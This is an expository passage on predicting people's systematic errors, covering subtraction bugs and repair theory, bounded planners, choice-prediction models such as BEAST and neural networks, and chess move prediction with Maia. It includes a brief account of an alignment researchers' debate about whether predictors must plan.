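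Simple choices offer a better test, because random answers push the results towards an even split and cannot by themselves create a majority for the gamble. The evidence from such choices conflicts. Data Colada describes an experiment by Wu in which people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when the options were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made nearly the same choices with mirrors as with lotteries.

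To examine the problem of confusion, Bernheim and colleagues made the absence of risk more obvious in some of their riskless tasks, and in the main experiment they checked whether participants understood each one. When people were not confused, risk aversion over small amounts and the common ratio effect were much weaker in riskless tasks than in risky ones. This supports the critics' explanation of why mirrors resemble lotteries, although Bernheim and colleagues studied different patterns from the fourfold one. They also warn that people may make mistakes in risky choices that their tests don't detect.

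*Note on When are Decisions Improvable* argues that researchers should combine several kinds of evidence before calling a pattern a mistake. Its example is people who discount delayed payments steeply at first and then more slowly. This pattern was stronger in people whose answers varied more when they saw the same list again, and it also appeared in similar tasks that involved no delay.

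## Predicting systematic errors by running the faulty process

A pupil who works out 52 − 17 and writes 45 instead of 35 has probably taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column. If she always subtracts this way, we can predict her answer to every problem by applying the same rule. Of the 405,450 subtraction problems with three-digit numbers in which the bottom number is no larger than the top one, she gets 136,125 right and the other 66 per cent wrong. The ones she gets right are those in which no column has the larger digit at the bottom.

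Suppose one predictor uses only her error rate and spreads that probability evenly over the 899 possible wrong answers. Its expected log loss is 7.4 bits per problem. A predictor that runs her rule has zero loss if she never slips. If she slips on one problem in twenty, and the predictor treats every answer a slip could produce as equally likely, its loss is about 0.8 bits. A better noise model would give more probability to answers close to the right one, but it still couldn't determine which of them she would give.

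Running her rule is emulation, but a predictor could get the same answers by working out the right answer and then adding a correction for each column with the larger digit at the bottom. The correction is twice the difference between the two digits, multiplied by the column's place value. For 52 − 17 it is 10, and 35 + 10 is 45. The two methods always agree, though presumably no child has ever used the second. Accurate predictions of wrong answers therefore don't prove that a predictor goes through the person's steps, which was the issue Christiano raised. Emulation does give some extra information, such as that the pupil won't cross out any digits to borrow.

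### Finding the procedure behind the answers

*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher thought for much of the school year that his arithmetic errors were random. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one, so he added 2,975 and 1,828 and got 3,191 instead of 4,803. That sum came from a word problem about a family's road trip, and the teacher, who saw only the answer, concluded that he was bad at word problems too. Anyone who knew his rule could have predicted his errors digit by digit. The same fault appeared in his multiplication, so they could have predicted his errors there before seeing him make any.

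Brown and colleagues found that pupils are remarkably good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones. They called the faults in these procedures *bugs*, after faults in computer programs. Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, presented a system meant to explain why a pupil makes a mistake as well as identify it. The system starts with a correct procedure, broken into its component skills, and represents a pupil's misunderstanding as a small change to that procedure. The computer can then run the altered procedure on the test problems and compare its answers with the pupil's.

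Attributing a pupil's errors to a bug in his procedure allows more specific predictions than attributing them to a missing skill. *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1983) describes a pupil who, when borrowing across a zero, skips the step that changes the zero to a nine. A teacher who notices only that the pupil has trouble with zeros can predict that he will get 305 − 117 wrong and 315 − 117 right. A teacher who knows the bug can also predict that he will answer 98 to the first problem instead of 188. The same pupil has a second bug that makes him write the repeated digit instead of zero when both digits in a column are equal, so he answers 24 to 34 − 14.

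Exact digits also help to separate bugs from slips, such as VanLehn's example of 7 − 3 = 5. Experts make slips too, and he treats them as noise. An error counts as systematic if some procedure produces the pupil's wrong answers, and Brown and his colleagues accepted a bug only if it accounted for a whole test. If wrong answers were spread evenly over 899 possibilities, a given procedure would match two of a pupil's wrong answers by chance only about once in 800,000 tries. But pupils with bugs also slip, so an analyst has to allow some mismatches, and each one allowed makes it easier to fit a wrong procedure.

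Burton later automated the diagnosis in a program called Debuggy, which by VanLehn's count found 76 bugs in the work of thousands of pupils learning subtraction. Other researchers found 68 in the addition of fractions and 57 in adding and subtracting signed numbers. Many bugs are rare, and even one that VanLehn calls moderately common turned up in only six of 375 pupils with bugs.

According to Orey and John K. Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, programs of this kind could not diagnose about half of the children they analysed. Some of these children may have bugs that nobody has catalogued, and others may switch procedures partway through a test, so their errors are not necessarily random. But a predictor that has only the catalogue can predict these errors no better than if they were random.

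### Where faulty procedures come from

A catalogue contains only bugs that someone has already seen. To predict new ones, Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, tried to derive the bugs from a few principles. They proposed that a pupil who lacks part of a procedure follows the rest until she reaches an *impasse*, a step she believes she cannot carry out. A computer program would stop there, but a pupil taking a test improvises a *repair* and carries on.

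Their model begins with a correct subtraction procedure written as twelve rules and deletes one. Suppose it deletes the rule for borrowing. On 52 − 17, a pupil following the remaining rules must subtract 7 from 2, which she cannot do. She might skip the step, give up on the problem or swap the digits. She might also go back to counting objects and reason that if she has two apples and someone takes seven, she has none left. The table gives the results of deleting this rule and of deleting the rule that adds ten to the column after borrowing.

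| Repair | Answer to 52 − 17 without the borrowing rule | Answer to 52 − 17 without the rule that adds ten |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the step | 4 and a blank | 3 and a blank |
| Give up | None | None |
| Swap the digits | 45 | 35 |
| Go back to counting | 40 | 30 |

One of these faulty procedures gives the right answer. The pupil reduces the 5 to a 4, forgets to add ten to the 2, and takes 2 from 7. The result is 5, the same as 12 − 7. On 53 − 17 the same procedure gives 34 instead of 36.

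A repair can also lead to another impasse. If the pupil has never learned to borrow from a zero, she may abandon the borrowing and return to the original column, where she still cannot do the subtraction and needs a second repair. Brown and VanLehn found no bug that required more than three repairs. The pupil in their model cannot look ahead to see where a repair will lead, and this produces some of the bugs they observed.

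Without further limits, the model would also produce absurd procedures that experienced diagnosticians agree no child would use, such as one that borrows correctly from a zero but not from any other digit. Brown and VanLehn therefore prevent the model from deleting an ordinary rule while keeping its special case, since children learn the ordinary rule first. They also add *critics*, which are rules about how finished work should look, such as not leaving a blank in the middle of an answer. The critic against blanks removes an absurd procedure, but it also removes a bug that real pupils have.

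The model produces 33 procedures. By December 1979, researchers had observed 21 of them in pupils' work. One was a correct way to subtract, one was absurd, and ten had not been seen. Only 16 of the 33 had been known bugs three months earlier, so some of the theory's predictions had since been confirmed. Those confirmed predictions are better evidence than a good fit to old data, because a theory with enough adjustable parts can fit any catalogue of bugs.

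But the theory accounts for only 21 of the 89 bugs that Brown and VanLehn list. They could raise the number of bugs it generated from 22 to 43 by allowing impasses under nine more conditions, such as a zero at the top of a column. They left this extension out because they had chosen the conditions to fit the data and had no principle that would generate them. Someone predicting errors on subtraction tests would do better to use the full catalogue of bugs. The theory would be more useful for a new skill with no catalogue, but only if it works outside subtraction, which Brown and VanLehn had not yet tested.

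### Errors that are systematic but not stable

The researchers at first assumed that pupils' bugs, like bugs in a computer program, stay until someone removes them. Brown and VanLehn write that their first reaction to evidence of unstable bugs was shock and disbelief. Some pupils had one bug on one test and a different bug a few days later, and a few switched bugs in the middle of a test. Others kept the same bug for months.

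Repair theory explains the changes between bugs by separating the gap in a pupil's knowledge from the repair. The gap stays the same, but the pupil may invent a different repair the next time she reaches the impasse. If this is right, she should switch only between bugs that are repairs to the same impasse. In 1980 the evidence for this prediction was mostly informal, but VanLehn (1987), in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, reports that researchers later found the predicted patterns.

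His main example involves pupils who always borrow from the leftmost column. Their textbooks introduced borrowing with two-column problems, in which the column next to the units is also the leftmost one. A pupil who learns to borrow from the column that is both leftmost and next to the units gets stuck on 365 − 109, where these are different columns. If she borrows from the leftmost column, she gets 166, and if she borrows from the column next to the units, she gets the right answer, 256. If she adds ten to the units without reducing any column, she gets 266.

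VanLehn reproduces a test on which one pupil did not reduce any column on three problems, then borrowed correctly on two, then borrowed from the leftmost column on seven. He marks a few other mistakes as slips.

Predicting that this pupil would keep one bug throughout would often have been wrong. A predictor given the impasse, and assigning equal probability to each of the three repairs, would have a loss of 1.58 bits per problem, far below the 7.4 bits of the predictor given only an error rate. It could do better still by predicting that the pupil would repeat the latest repair, which would have been right on nine of the eleven problems after the first because the repairs came in runs. The best forecast therefore combines emulation with a noise model, running the pupil's procedure up to the impasse and then assigning probabilities to the possible repairs.

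If this pupil were asked 365 − 109 twice, she might give two different answers, and a test of consistency would count the difference as random error. That would be misleading, because all her answers would come from a short list that a predictor could have drawn up in advance. The list includes the correct answer, so a right answer from her is weak evidence that she knows how to borrow.

### People who plan badly

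Children make systematic errors in subtraction, a procedure they learn from a teacher, but people also make systematic errors when they have to work out for themselves what to do. Researchers can make a planner, a program that searches for actions leading to a goal, resemble a person by limiting its search or changing the assumptions it uses.

In 2016, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman published a model of people with false beliefs and preferences that are inconsistent over time. To predict what someone with a false belief will do, a predictor runs the model's planner on the world as that person believes it to be. If a man has not heard that a café closed last week, the planner predicts that he will go there.

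For inconsistent preferences, the fault is in how the planner values delayed rewards. Suppose a man values a reward R that is t minutes away at R/(1 + t). Lunch at a café is worth 10 to him and takes five minutes to reach, on a route that passes a doughnut shop after three minutes. A doughnut is worth 6. When he sets out, lunch is worth 10/6, or 1.67, and the doughnut 6/4, or 1.50, so he heads for the café. At the shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and lunch only 10/3, or 3.33, so he eats the doughnut. If he could foresee this when he set out, he would prefer a route that avoids the shop and takes half a minute longer, since lunch would then be worth 10/6.5, or 1.54, which is still more than the doughnut's 1.50. A softmax rule based on his preferences when he set out would treat the doughnut as a random error, although he stops for one every time he takes the short route.

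*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner that can make three kinds of mistake. It can temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, as when someone spelling "pear" with lettered blocks aims for "paer". It can also plan too few steps ahead, and it has a small probability of taking an action it did not plan.

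The planning errors come from a limited search. At each step the program picks a state s to explore with probability proportional to

e^(−f(s)/γ), where f(s) = c(s) + h(s)

Here c(s) is the cost of reaching the state, h(s) is a rough guess at the remaining cost to the goal, and γ sets how random the search is. Each time the program plans, it draws a random limit on the number of states it can explore, and it stops when it finds the goal or reaches that limit. It then follows the partial plan and searches again when the plan runs out.

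In one task, a character in a maze has to collect a coloured gem, and some gems are behind locked doors. Each key opens one door. The program estimates how much remains to be done from distance and ignores doors, so the character may use its only key on the nearest door and get stuck behind the next one. With a larger search budget, it would collect the other keys first.

Alanqary and colleagues designed the characters' moves in the maze themselves, asked people to watch and say which goal the character was pursuing, and compared these judgments with the model's. They did not use the model to predict what people do in the maze. In one sequence, a character opened the first of two doors to a red gem and could then go no further. Viewers recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the door, and the model inferred the same goal at the same point. A Boltzmann model, which plans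 perfectly and adds noise only to the actions, shifted its inference towards a yellow gem because that was the only one still within reach.

The model's probabilities correlated at 0.87 with the average judgments of 18 viewers in the maze task and at 0.86 with those of 27 viewers in the spelling task. In both tasks, it fitted the judgments better overall than the Boltzmann model or versions that left out one kind of mistake. The researchers chose each model's parameter values to fit these same judgments, but the full model also did better with most of the other values they tried.

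The extra detail did not always help. When the maze character's only errors were mistaken moves, models with only action noise did slightly better. The Boltzmann model also did well on the spelling task's planning mistakes, possibly because the character needed only one or two moves to undo them. A planning error so quickly undone looks much like a slip, so a predictor gains little by modelling its cause.

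These results are good evidence that people allow for bad planning when they interpret what others do, but weaker evidence that the model could predict a real person's next move, because no real person made the moves. The viewers' reports also suggest that people can make such inferences without identifying the mistake. In the spelling task, they noticed 70 per cent of the mistakes when asked, but correctly identified mistaken actions only 20 per cent of the time.

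Other researchers have fitted limited planners to people's own decisions. In 2023, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues published a model of how people play a version of noughts and crosses in which the winner needs four in a row. The model scores positions by counting simple patterns, searches the most promising moves and sometimes overlooks a pattern. When they fitted it to individual players, they found that better players searched deeper. Athul Paul Jacob, Abhishek Gupta and Jacob Andreas developed a method that assumes everyone runs the same search but stops at different points, and estimates each person's stopping point from their behaviour. It matched or beat Boltzmann models at inferring simulated agents' goals from their routes, inferring what people meant from what they said, and predicting people's chess moves.

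A search budget includes information that the softmax parameter β leaves out. A low β makes every error more likely, especially small ones. A player who looks two moves ahead will avoid traps that are two moves deep, even if a low β would make her seem tired or careless, and will walk into traps that are three moves deep, even if they lose her the game. Suppose a predictor thinks a player is equally likely to look two or four moves ahead, and that a player who looks two moves ahead falls into a three-move trap 90 per cent of the time, while one who looks four moves ahead does so 5 per cent of the time. After seeing her fall into one, the predictor should be about 95 per cent sure that she looks only two moves ahead, and it can then predict her errors in positions new to both of them.

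### Does predicting a planner require planning?

Designers built a planner into all these predictors. AI safety researchers have argued about whether a predictor that learns from data could do without one. Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, presented an argument she attributed to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If a system predicts a person's plans well, there must be some explanation of how it does so. It could simulate the person physically, but that would take far too much computation. It could instead work out the person's goal and use its own ability to plan towards it. On this view, nobody could be confident in the predictions without understanding how the system plans, and the theory of good planning still has unsolved problems.

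A sceptic replied that there are options between a physical simulation and a built-in planner. Neural networks and similar models can learn an approximate description of how a person thinks, and people's behaviour seems fairly predictable from models that leave out most of the brain. A system can predict the weather without a special faculty for it, and he saw no reason why predicting planners should be different.

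Taylor answered that much of human planning consists of deciding what to think about next. If someone solves a hard mathematical problem by breaking it into parts, a predictor with limited hardware may have to do the same, and it will waste computation if it chooses unhelpful parts. It would then need to direct its own thinking at least as well as the person does, even if its intermediate steps differ. She thought this was clear when a person thinks for two weeks and less clear when they think for a minute, because pattern recognition might be enough for a minute's thought.

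The interlocutor objected that this was a different argument. The original claim was that a predictor needs to plan in order to emulate a planner, but Taylor was now saying that any hard prediction requires some decisions about what to compute. He was more doubtful that these decisions needed a deep theory. Taylor agreed that a system could learn to plan without anyone understanding how, and said the more controversial claim was about safety. A system might become good at planning before it became good at recognising what people want, and would then sometimes produce competent plans for the wrong goal. She added that she was not completely convinced by the argument she was presenting.

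By the end they disagreed less about whether a predictor would plan than about whether its builders needed to understand the planning. On the narrower point, Taylor's case is strong for long tasks. But the person in her example presumably solves the problem, and a correct answer is the same whatever method produces it. A predictor that plans well can therefore predict a competent person's answer without resembling the person. In the maze, however, a perfect planner would wrongly expect the character to collect the other keys first, because it plans better than the character does. To predict the character's mistake, a predictor needs a limited planner or some other way to work out where a limited planner would fail.

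In subtraction, one can also predict the smaller-from-larger bug exactly by applying a correction to the right answer. It is harder to imagine such a correction for someone who has worked on a proof for two weeks and made a mistake on the third day that affected everything afterwards. None of the experiments on bugs or mazes used tasks that long, so they do not test Taylor's claim about them.

### When emulation pays

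Kulveit suggested that emulation is often the simplest way to predict a systematic error. It works unusually well for subtraction because nearly all the bugs are small changes to the correct procedure, so a predictor that can already subtract needs little extra information to represent one. Choosing one bug from a catalogue of 76 takes about 6.2 bits. Using the right bug saves about 6.6 bits on each three-digit problem, even if the pupil slips one time in twenty, so a single problem is enough to recover the bits used to choose it. Compiling the catalogue takes much more than choosing from it, but the predictor can reuse it for thousands of pupils.

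The procedure's advantage over a table of past answers comes from the variety of problems. A table of 1,000 past answers would cover only about a quarter of 1 per cent of the three-digit problems and could not predict the pupil's answers to the rest. If she faced the same ten problems every day, a table with ten rows would predict her answers just as well as the procedure. The table would still work if her errors had no common cause.

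Emulation also needs less data from each person if the predictor already has a good list of candidate procedures, because a few well-chosen problems can then identify the bug. Without such a list, the predictor needs more answers because it has to discover the procedure from them. *A Framework for Cognitive Diagnosis* addresses this problem by using machine learning to infer faulty subtraction strategies. The diagnostic programs could not classify half of the children, which shows how often the list is incomplete, even for a skill that schools teach in about ten lessons.

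Sometimes several procedures fit the same answers. A pupil who answers 47 to 50 − 17 may always take the smaller digit from the larger, or she may borrow correctly except when the top digit is zero, when she copies down the bottom digit. The first procedure gives 45 for 52 − 17 and the second gives the right answer, 35. Until the predictor has seen her answer to a problem that separates them, it should divide its probability between the two. If they are equally likely, the uncertainty adds one bit to its loss when their answers differ and nothing when they match. Brown and VanLehn warn that a good set of separating problems is extremely hard to devise, even for expert teachers. If the test is spread over several days, the pupil's bugs may change in the meantime. They therefore recommend studying procedures short enough for a pupil to complete many problems in one sitting.

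The amount of computation the procedure needs also matters. A computer can run a subtraction bug almost instantly, but Alanqary and colleagues had to average ten runs of their program to infer the goals in each maze sequence, and each run tracked 300 simulated characters with different goals and plans. The computation grows quickly with the length of the task, since a planner that considers ten options at each step has a thousand sequences to consider after three steps and a million after six. A predictor can save computation by cutting the search short, as programmers do when they weaken a chess engine to play like an amateur. But this predicts the amateur's errors only if they come from looking too few moves ahead, rather than from misjudging the positions she does consider.

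## Learning human errors from records of choices and chess moves

A predictor can also learn people's errors by fitting a flexible function, such as a neural network, to a large record of situations and responses. This doesn't require running any version of the procedure that produces the errors, or knowing why people make them. Researchers have compared this approach with psychological theories for predicting choices between gambles, and with weakened chess engines for predicting chess moves.

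### Ninety gambles

In 2015, the organisers of the Choice Prediction Competition asked researchers to predict how often people would choose each of two gambles. Entrants could fit their models to 90 problems. The organisers supplied a model of their own, BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), in which a simulated person chooses gamble A over gamble B if

(BEV_A − BEV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + e > 0

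BEV is the person's best estimate of a gamble's expected value, and e is a normally distributed error. ST is the average of a few outcomes that the person imagines. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) describes a version with at most three imagined outcomes, which come from one of four "sampling tools". One tool draws outcomes with their true probabilities. Another draws all outcomes with equal probability, a third uses only whether a payoff is a gain or a loss, and the fourth always gives the worst outcome.

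Suppose the choice is between $5 for sure and a 50 per cent chance of $8. The sure payment's expected value is $1 higher. If the simulated person assumes the worst, the gamble pays nothing, which adds $5 to the sure payment's advantage. If she instead imagines one unbiased draw that comes up $8, the gamble gains $3 and ends up $2 ahead, before the error term is added. For a 1 per cent chance of $100, the tool that treats outcomes as equally likely produces $100 in half of its draws, which makes unlikely prizes look too attractive.

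BEAST is therefore a form of emulation, with a noise term and some randomness in the steps. To get one predicted proportion, *How Many Mechanisms?* simulated 1,500 people making 25 choices each.

In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues compared BEAST with machine learning on the 2015 data. They scored each method by its mean squared error in predicting the proportion of people who chose a gamble. The square root of this error is roughly how far off a typical prediction was.

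| Method | Mean squared error | Square root, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, given only the gambles | 0.0739 | 27 |
| Best other learning method, given only the gambles | 0.0552 | 23 |
| BEAST | 0.0099 | 10 |
| Competition winner, a modified BEAST | 0.0088 | 9 |
| Random forest, given quantities taken from BEAST | 0.0087 | 9 |
| Ensemble, also given BEAST's prediction | 0.0070 | 8 |
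| Neural network pretrained on BEAST | 0.0053 | 7 |

With so few problems, a network trained from scratch did far worse than BEAST. Bourgin and colleagues therefore generated about 100,000 new problems, used BEAST to predict the choices, and trained a network to reproduce those predictions. They then continued the training on the human data in very small steps, so that the network could correct BEAST's errors without losing what it had learned from BEAST. The finished network takes only the description of the gambles as input, so it predicts the results of an emulation without running one.

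A second competition in 2018 provided 210 training problems. The winner was BEAST-GB, which Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) describe in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*. It uses gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in turn, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The inputs incorporate a behavioural theory, so the trees can mainly correct that theory's errors. BEAST-GB had an error of 0.0057, compared with 0.0070 for an updated BEAST, and Bourgin and colleagues later reached 0.0048 with a pretrained network. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) counts the 2018 competition as a case of fairly generic machine learning beating psychological theories, although BEAST-GB itself incorporates a psychological theory.

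The differences among the best methods deserve some caution. Bourgin and colleagues tried about 20,000 network settings, and they also found that BEAST's score varied widely between samples the size of the 2018 training set. The gap between a theory and an unaided network is much too large for this to explain, but it might explain the gap between 0.0057 and 0.0048.

### Thirteen thousand gambles

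To find out what happens with more data, Bourgin and colleagues collected a dataset called choices13k on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. It contains 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems, with an average of 16 people per problem.

Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, used this experiment to test a series of theories, each with fewer restrictions than the last. They wrote the theories as neural networks and let the data determine the details. In expected utility theory, the value of a gamble is

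V = Σ p u(x)

where p is the probability of payoff x. The network has to keep this form but can learn any utility function u. Prospect theory also lets it learn a function π that distorts the probabilities:

V = Σ π(p) v(x)

A more flexible network can assign any value to a gamble, as long as the value does not depend on the alternative. The preferences it predicts must therefore still be transitive, apart from noise. The most flexible network takes both gambles as input together and has no such restriction.

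The network with the fewest constraints fit the data best. According to *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology*, the classic theories left much of the variation unexplained even with the functions that best fit the data. Peterson and colleagues then found a model that did well and was easier to interpret, in which people use a mixture of older theories that depends on features of the gambles, such as the largest and smallest payoffs and how much the payoffs vary.

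The free networks needed a lot of data to perform best. Bourgin and colleagues trained the same kind of network with and without pretraining on BEAST, using different shares of a training set of about 10,400 problems. The advantage of pretraining almost vanished as the amount of data grew.

| Training problems (approximate) | Reduction in mean squared error from pretraining |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.023 |
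| 2,600 | 0.0009 |
| 5,200 | 0.0003 |
| 7,800 | 0.0002 |
| 10,400 | 0.00002 |

When trained on 100 problems, the network without pretraining had an error of 0.039, higher than BEAST's error of about 0.025 on choices13k. With 2,600 problems, the network's error was only 0.0009 higher than that of the pretrained version, which had already fallen to 0.0138 with 4 per cent of the data. The network without pretraining must therefore have overtaken BEAST between 100 and 2,600 problems. With all the data, both versions had an error of about 0.0095.

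No predictor given only the gambles could eliminate all of that remaining error. Each target is a proportion based on about 16 people making five choices each. If opinion on a problem is evenly divided and all 80 choices are independent, sampling alone adds an error of 0.25/80, or 0.003. If each person makes the same choice all five times, sampling adds 0.25/16, or 0.016. The true figure lies between these, so the networks may already be close to the limit, but we can't tell how close from the error alone.

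The result extends beyond gambles. NOMIS Foundation's *The Computer Science of Human Decisions* describes a network trained on over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games. The network predicted people's first moves better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour did. The older theories that Fudenberg and colleagues tested captured about two-thirds of the predictable variation in some sets of games, leaving room for a network to improve on them.

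Theory may still be useful when a model has more than a few thousand problems to train on. Plonsky and colleagues report that, in two large datasets, BEAST-GB predicts better than neural networks trained on extensive data and better than dozens of behavioural models. This is probably because BEAST-GB has the theory among its inputs for every problem, including problems unlike any in the training data, whereas pretraining only gives a network a starting point that enough human data will overwrite. As an input, the theory can be useful even if its own predictions are often wrong, provided that it is wrong in ways the trees can learn.

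### The same gambles with different people

Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, trained networks on either the 2015 laboratory data or choices13k and tested each network on both. The networks trained on the 13,000 problems in choices13k did not do well on the smaller laboratory set, even though its problems were of the same kind. The table gives mean squared errors on the test problems.

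| Predictor | Laboratory data | choices13k |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0098 | 0.0253 |
| Network trained on laboratory data, after pretraining | 0.0053 | 0.0277 |
| Network trained on choices13k | 0.0194 | 0.0130 |
| Laboratory network with added noise | 0.0143 | 0.0153 |

The network trained on choices13k predicted the laboratory choices about half as well as BEAST did, though it was trained on over a hundred times as many problems as the competition's entrants had. Overfitting can't be the main explanation, because the network predicted choices well on new problems from choices13k. The people in the two datasets must have behaved differently.

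Thomas and colleagues looked for the gambles on which the two networks disagreed most. Features that measure how clearly one gamble is better than the other best predicted the disagreement. When one gamble was plainly better, the online participants chose it less often than the laboratory participants did, so their choices were closer to an even split. The researchers suspected that the online participants' choices were just noisier. They tested this by taking the laboratory network, assuming that some people guess, and adding noise to the choices of the rest.

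This change accounted for more than half of the discrepancy between the datasets. The altered network predicted choices13k better than any other model that had not been trained on that dataset. It predicted the laboratory data worse than before, as expected if laboratory participants are less noisy.

This is an argument for modelling systematic and random error separately. A single large network learns the two together, so when it is applied to a more careful group of people, it cannot lower the noise without changing the rest. A predictor with a separate noise model can adjust to a new group by relearning a few numbers. The evidence is not conclusive, because part of the discrepancy remains and a real difference in preferences could also pull choices towards an even split. But the noise explanation fits best when one gamble is better whatever a person's attitude to risk, which is where preferences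 should matter least.

### Different gambles

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, compared the two approaches across many groups of participants. The task was to predict the sure payment that a person would value as much as a lottery with two outcomes. They fitted each method to some groups and tested it on others. To allow for the fact that some groups are harder to predict, they divided each error by the lowest error that any of their methods reached when fitted to the test group itself:

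normalised transfer error = error of the transferred model / best error after fitting to the new group

A score of 1 means that using data from elsewhere did not increase the error, and a score of 3 means that it tripled the error.

Within a single group, random forests and kernel regression, another flexible method, predicted slightly better than expected utility or cumulative prospect theory in most cases. Across groups, the theories were more reliable. The middle 90 per cent of scores, where higher is worse, ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, so the forest sometimes transferred well but sometimes predicted very badly.

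Andrews and colleagues then compared only groups that had valued the same lotteries. All the methods scored nearly the same, so new people were not the problem. The flexible methods did worse when the new group faced different lotteries. This makes sense because a random forest predicts an average of the answers to similar lotteries in its training data. If the largest prize there was $20, it will value a 50 per cent chance of $200 as if the prize were about $20. Prospect theory, by contrast, applies the same formula to a prize of any size.

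The two studies identify different ways a learned predictor can fail. In Andrews and colleagues' data the questions changed, and a theory helped because it can be used to predict answers to questions nobody has asked yet. Thomas and colleagues' data showed people answering much the same kind of question differently. BEAST did hardly better on these data than the laboratory network, but adjusting for noise helped. BEAST-GB may offer some protection against both problems, since Plonsky and colleagues report that it generalised robustly to experimental contexts it had not seen.

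### One utility function and a random component

Economists normally use a separate model for each kind of choice. Aguiar (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour*, tested whether one model could predict a person's choices about risk, delay, losses and sharing money with others. The data came from 1,000 American adults who each completed 26 price lists. On a price list, one option becomes steadily more attractive from row to row, and the person's answer is the row at which they switch to it.

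Aguiar used TabFM, a neural network that Google trained on artificial tables of data. Without changing the network, he gave it a table of 100 people's answers to the target question and to other questions. He then gave it a new person's answers to the other questions and had it predict that person's answer to the target question.

The network's prediction was within two rows of the truth 70 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the median answer of the same 100 people. Nearly all of the improvement came from the person's own choices. The network still reached 69 per cent without age, income, test scores and the rest of the personal profile, but it fell to 32 per cent, worse than the median, when it had the profile and no choices. The improvement disappeared when Aguiar mixed up the choices so that each row combined the answers of different people.

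These figures slightly overstate the network's accuracy, because most target questions were similar to some of the visible ones. When Aguiar hid a whole domain, such as every question about losses, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, only about 6 points above the median. A person's errors and tastes in one domain carry over to others, but not very strongly.

His next step separates systematic behaviour from noise. TabFM summarises each person and question in 2,048 numbers. Aguiar compressed these to 128 and used one fixed set of weights to turn them into μ, the share of rows on which the person would ideally choose the first option. If an answer s implies a share between 0 and 1, its utility is

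V(s) = −|s − μ|

The best answer is the one closest to μ. The softmax rule, with β fixed at 1, then turns the utilities into probabilities.

The weights, the utility function and the noise distribution are the same for all 26 questions. Individual differences enter only through the network's summary.

This much simpler model was within two rows 66 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the full network on the same people. The simpler model kept 85 per cent of the network's reduction in error. It kept 78 per cent even when Aguiar estimated the weights without any answers from the target domain, though the network's summary still drew on other people's answers to the target question. One valuation rule therefore seems to capture most of what the network learned, but the rule relies heavily on the network to put unlike questions into a common form.

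The random component is less convincing. Aguiar fixed the size of the noise in advance, and his tests use only the most likely answer, which does not depend on that size. He does not claim that the probabilities are accurate, and they can't be. A list with 15 rows has 16 possible answers, and if μ falls on one near the middle, the formula gives that answer a probability of only 8 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for guessing evenly. Yet the model predicts the exact answer correctly 15 per cent of the time. Multiplying the utilities by about four would raise the probability to that level. A predictor scored by log loss would need to estimate this multiplier, and possibly a different one for each person or domain.

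### Weakened engines and Maia

Chess is useful for studying human errors because computers play so much better than people that they can identify most mistakes. Websites such as Lichess also publish records of huge numbers of games, with each player's rating. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent against them.

Programmers can weaken a chess engine by cutting its search short or by having it occasionally choose an inferior move. Both methods can bring its results down to an amateur's level, but its mistakes differ from an amateur's. A shallow search misses only what lies beyond its depth, whereas an amateur might follow a series of checks for five moves, because each check leaves few replies, and then overlook a knight that can take her queen. An engine that errs at random may give away a piece in a position where no amateur would consider it.

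In 2020, Reid McIlroy-Young, Siddhartha Sen, Jon Kleinberg and Ashton Anderson measured how often chess engines choose the move that a person played. Versions of the engine Stockfish with different search depths matched between about 33 and 41 per cent of moves. All the versions, including the shallow ones, predicted strong players better than weak ones, because they were finding good moves, which strong players make more often. This suggests that a shallow search does not make an engine play like a weak player.

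The researchers then trained a network called Maia to predict human moves rather than to win. They made nine versions, each for a different rating level from 1100 to 1900, and trained each on 12 million games between players at about its level. Maia takes in the position and the last few moves and gives a probability to every legal move, without looking ahead.

Maia correctly predicted roughly half of all the players' moves. Each version did best on players near its own rating, and accuracy peaked at about 52 per cent for the strongest players. Accuracy was lowest, at about 46 per cent, when the 1900 version predicted players rated 1100, but this was still about as good as the best result from any conventional engine. Maia also predicted the exact move in about a quarter of serious blunders. Because a position has around 30 legal moves, many of which may be bad, this is strong evidence that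 blunders have a systematic part shared by players at the same level.

Some later models predict the average player better than Maia does. Maia-2, from 2024, replaced Maia's nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. It correctly predicted about two percentage points more moves. Its predictions were also more consistent from one rating to the next, whereas the separate networks' predictions for the same position could differ erratically. Allie, which Yiming Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, is a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that takes the whole game so far as input. It correctly predicted about 56 per cent of moves in fast games, compared with about 52 per cent for Maia, and also predicted how long players would think.

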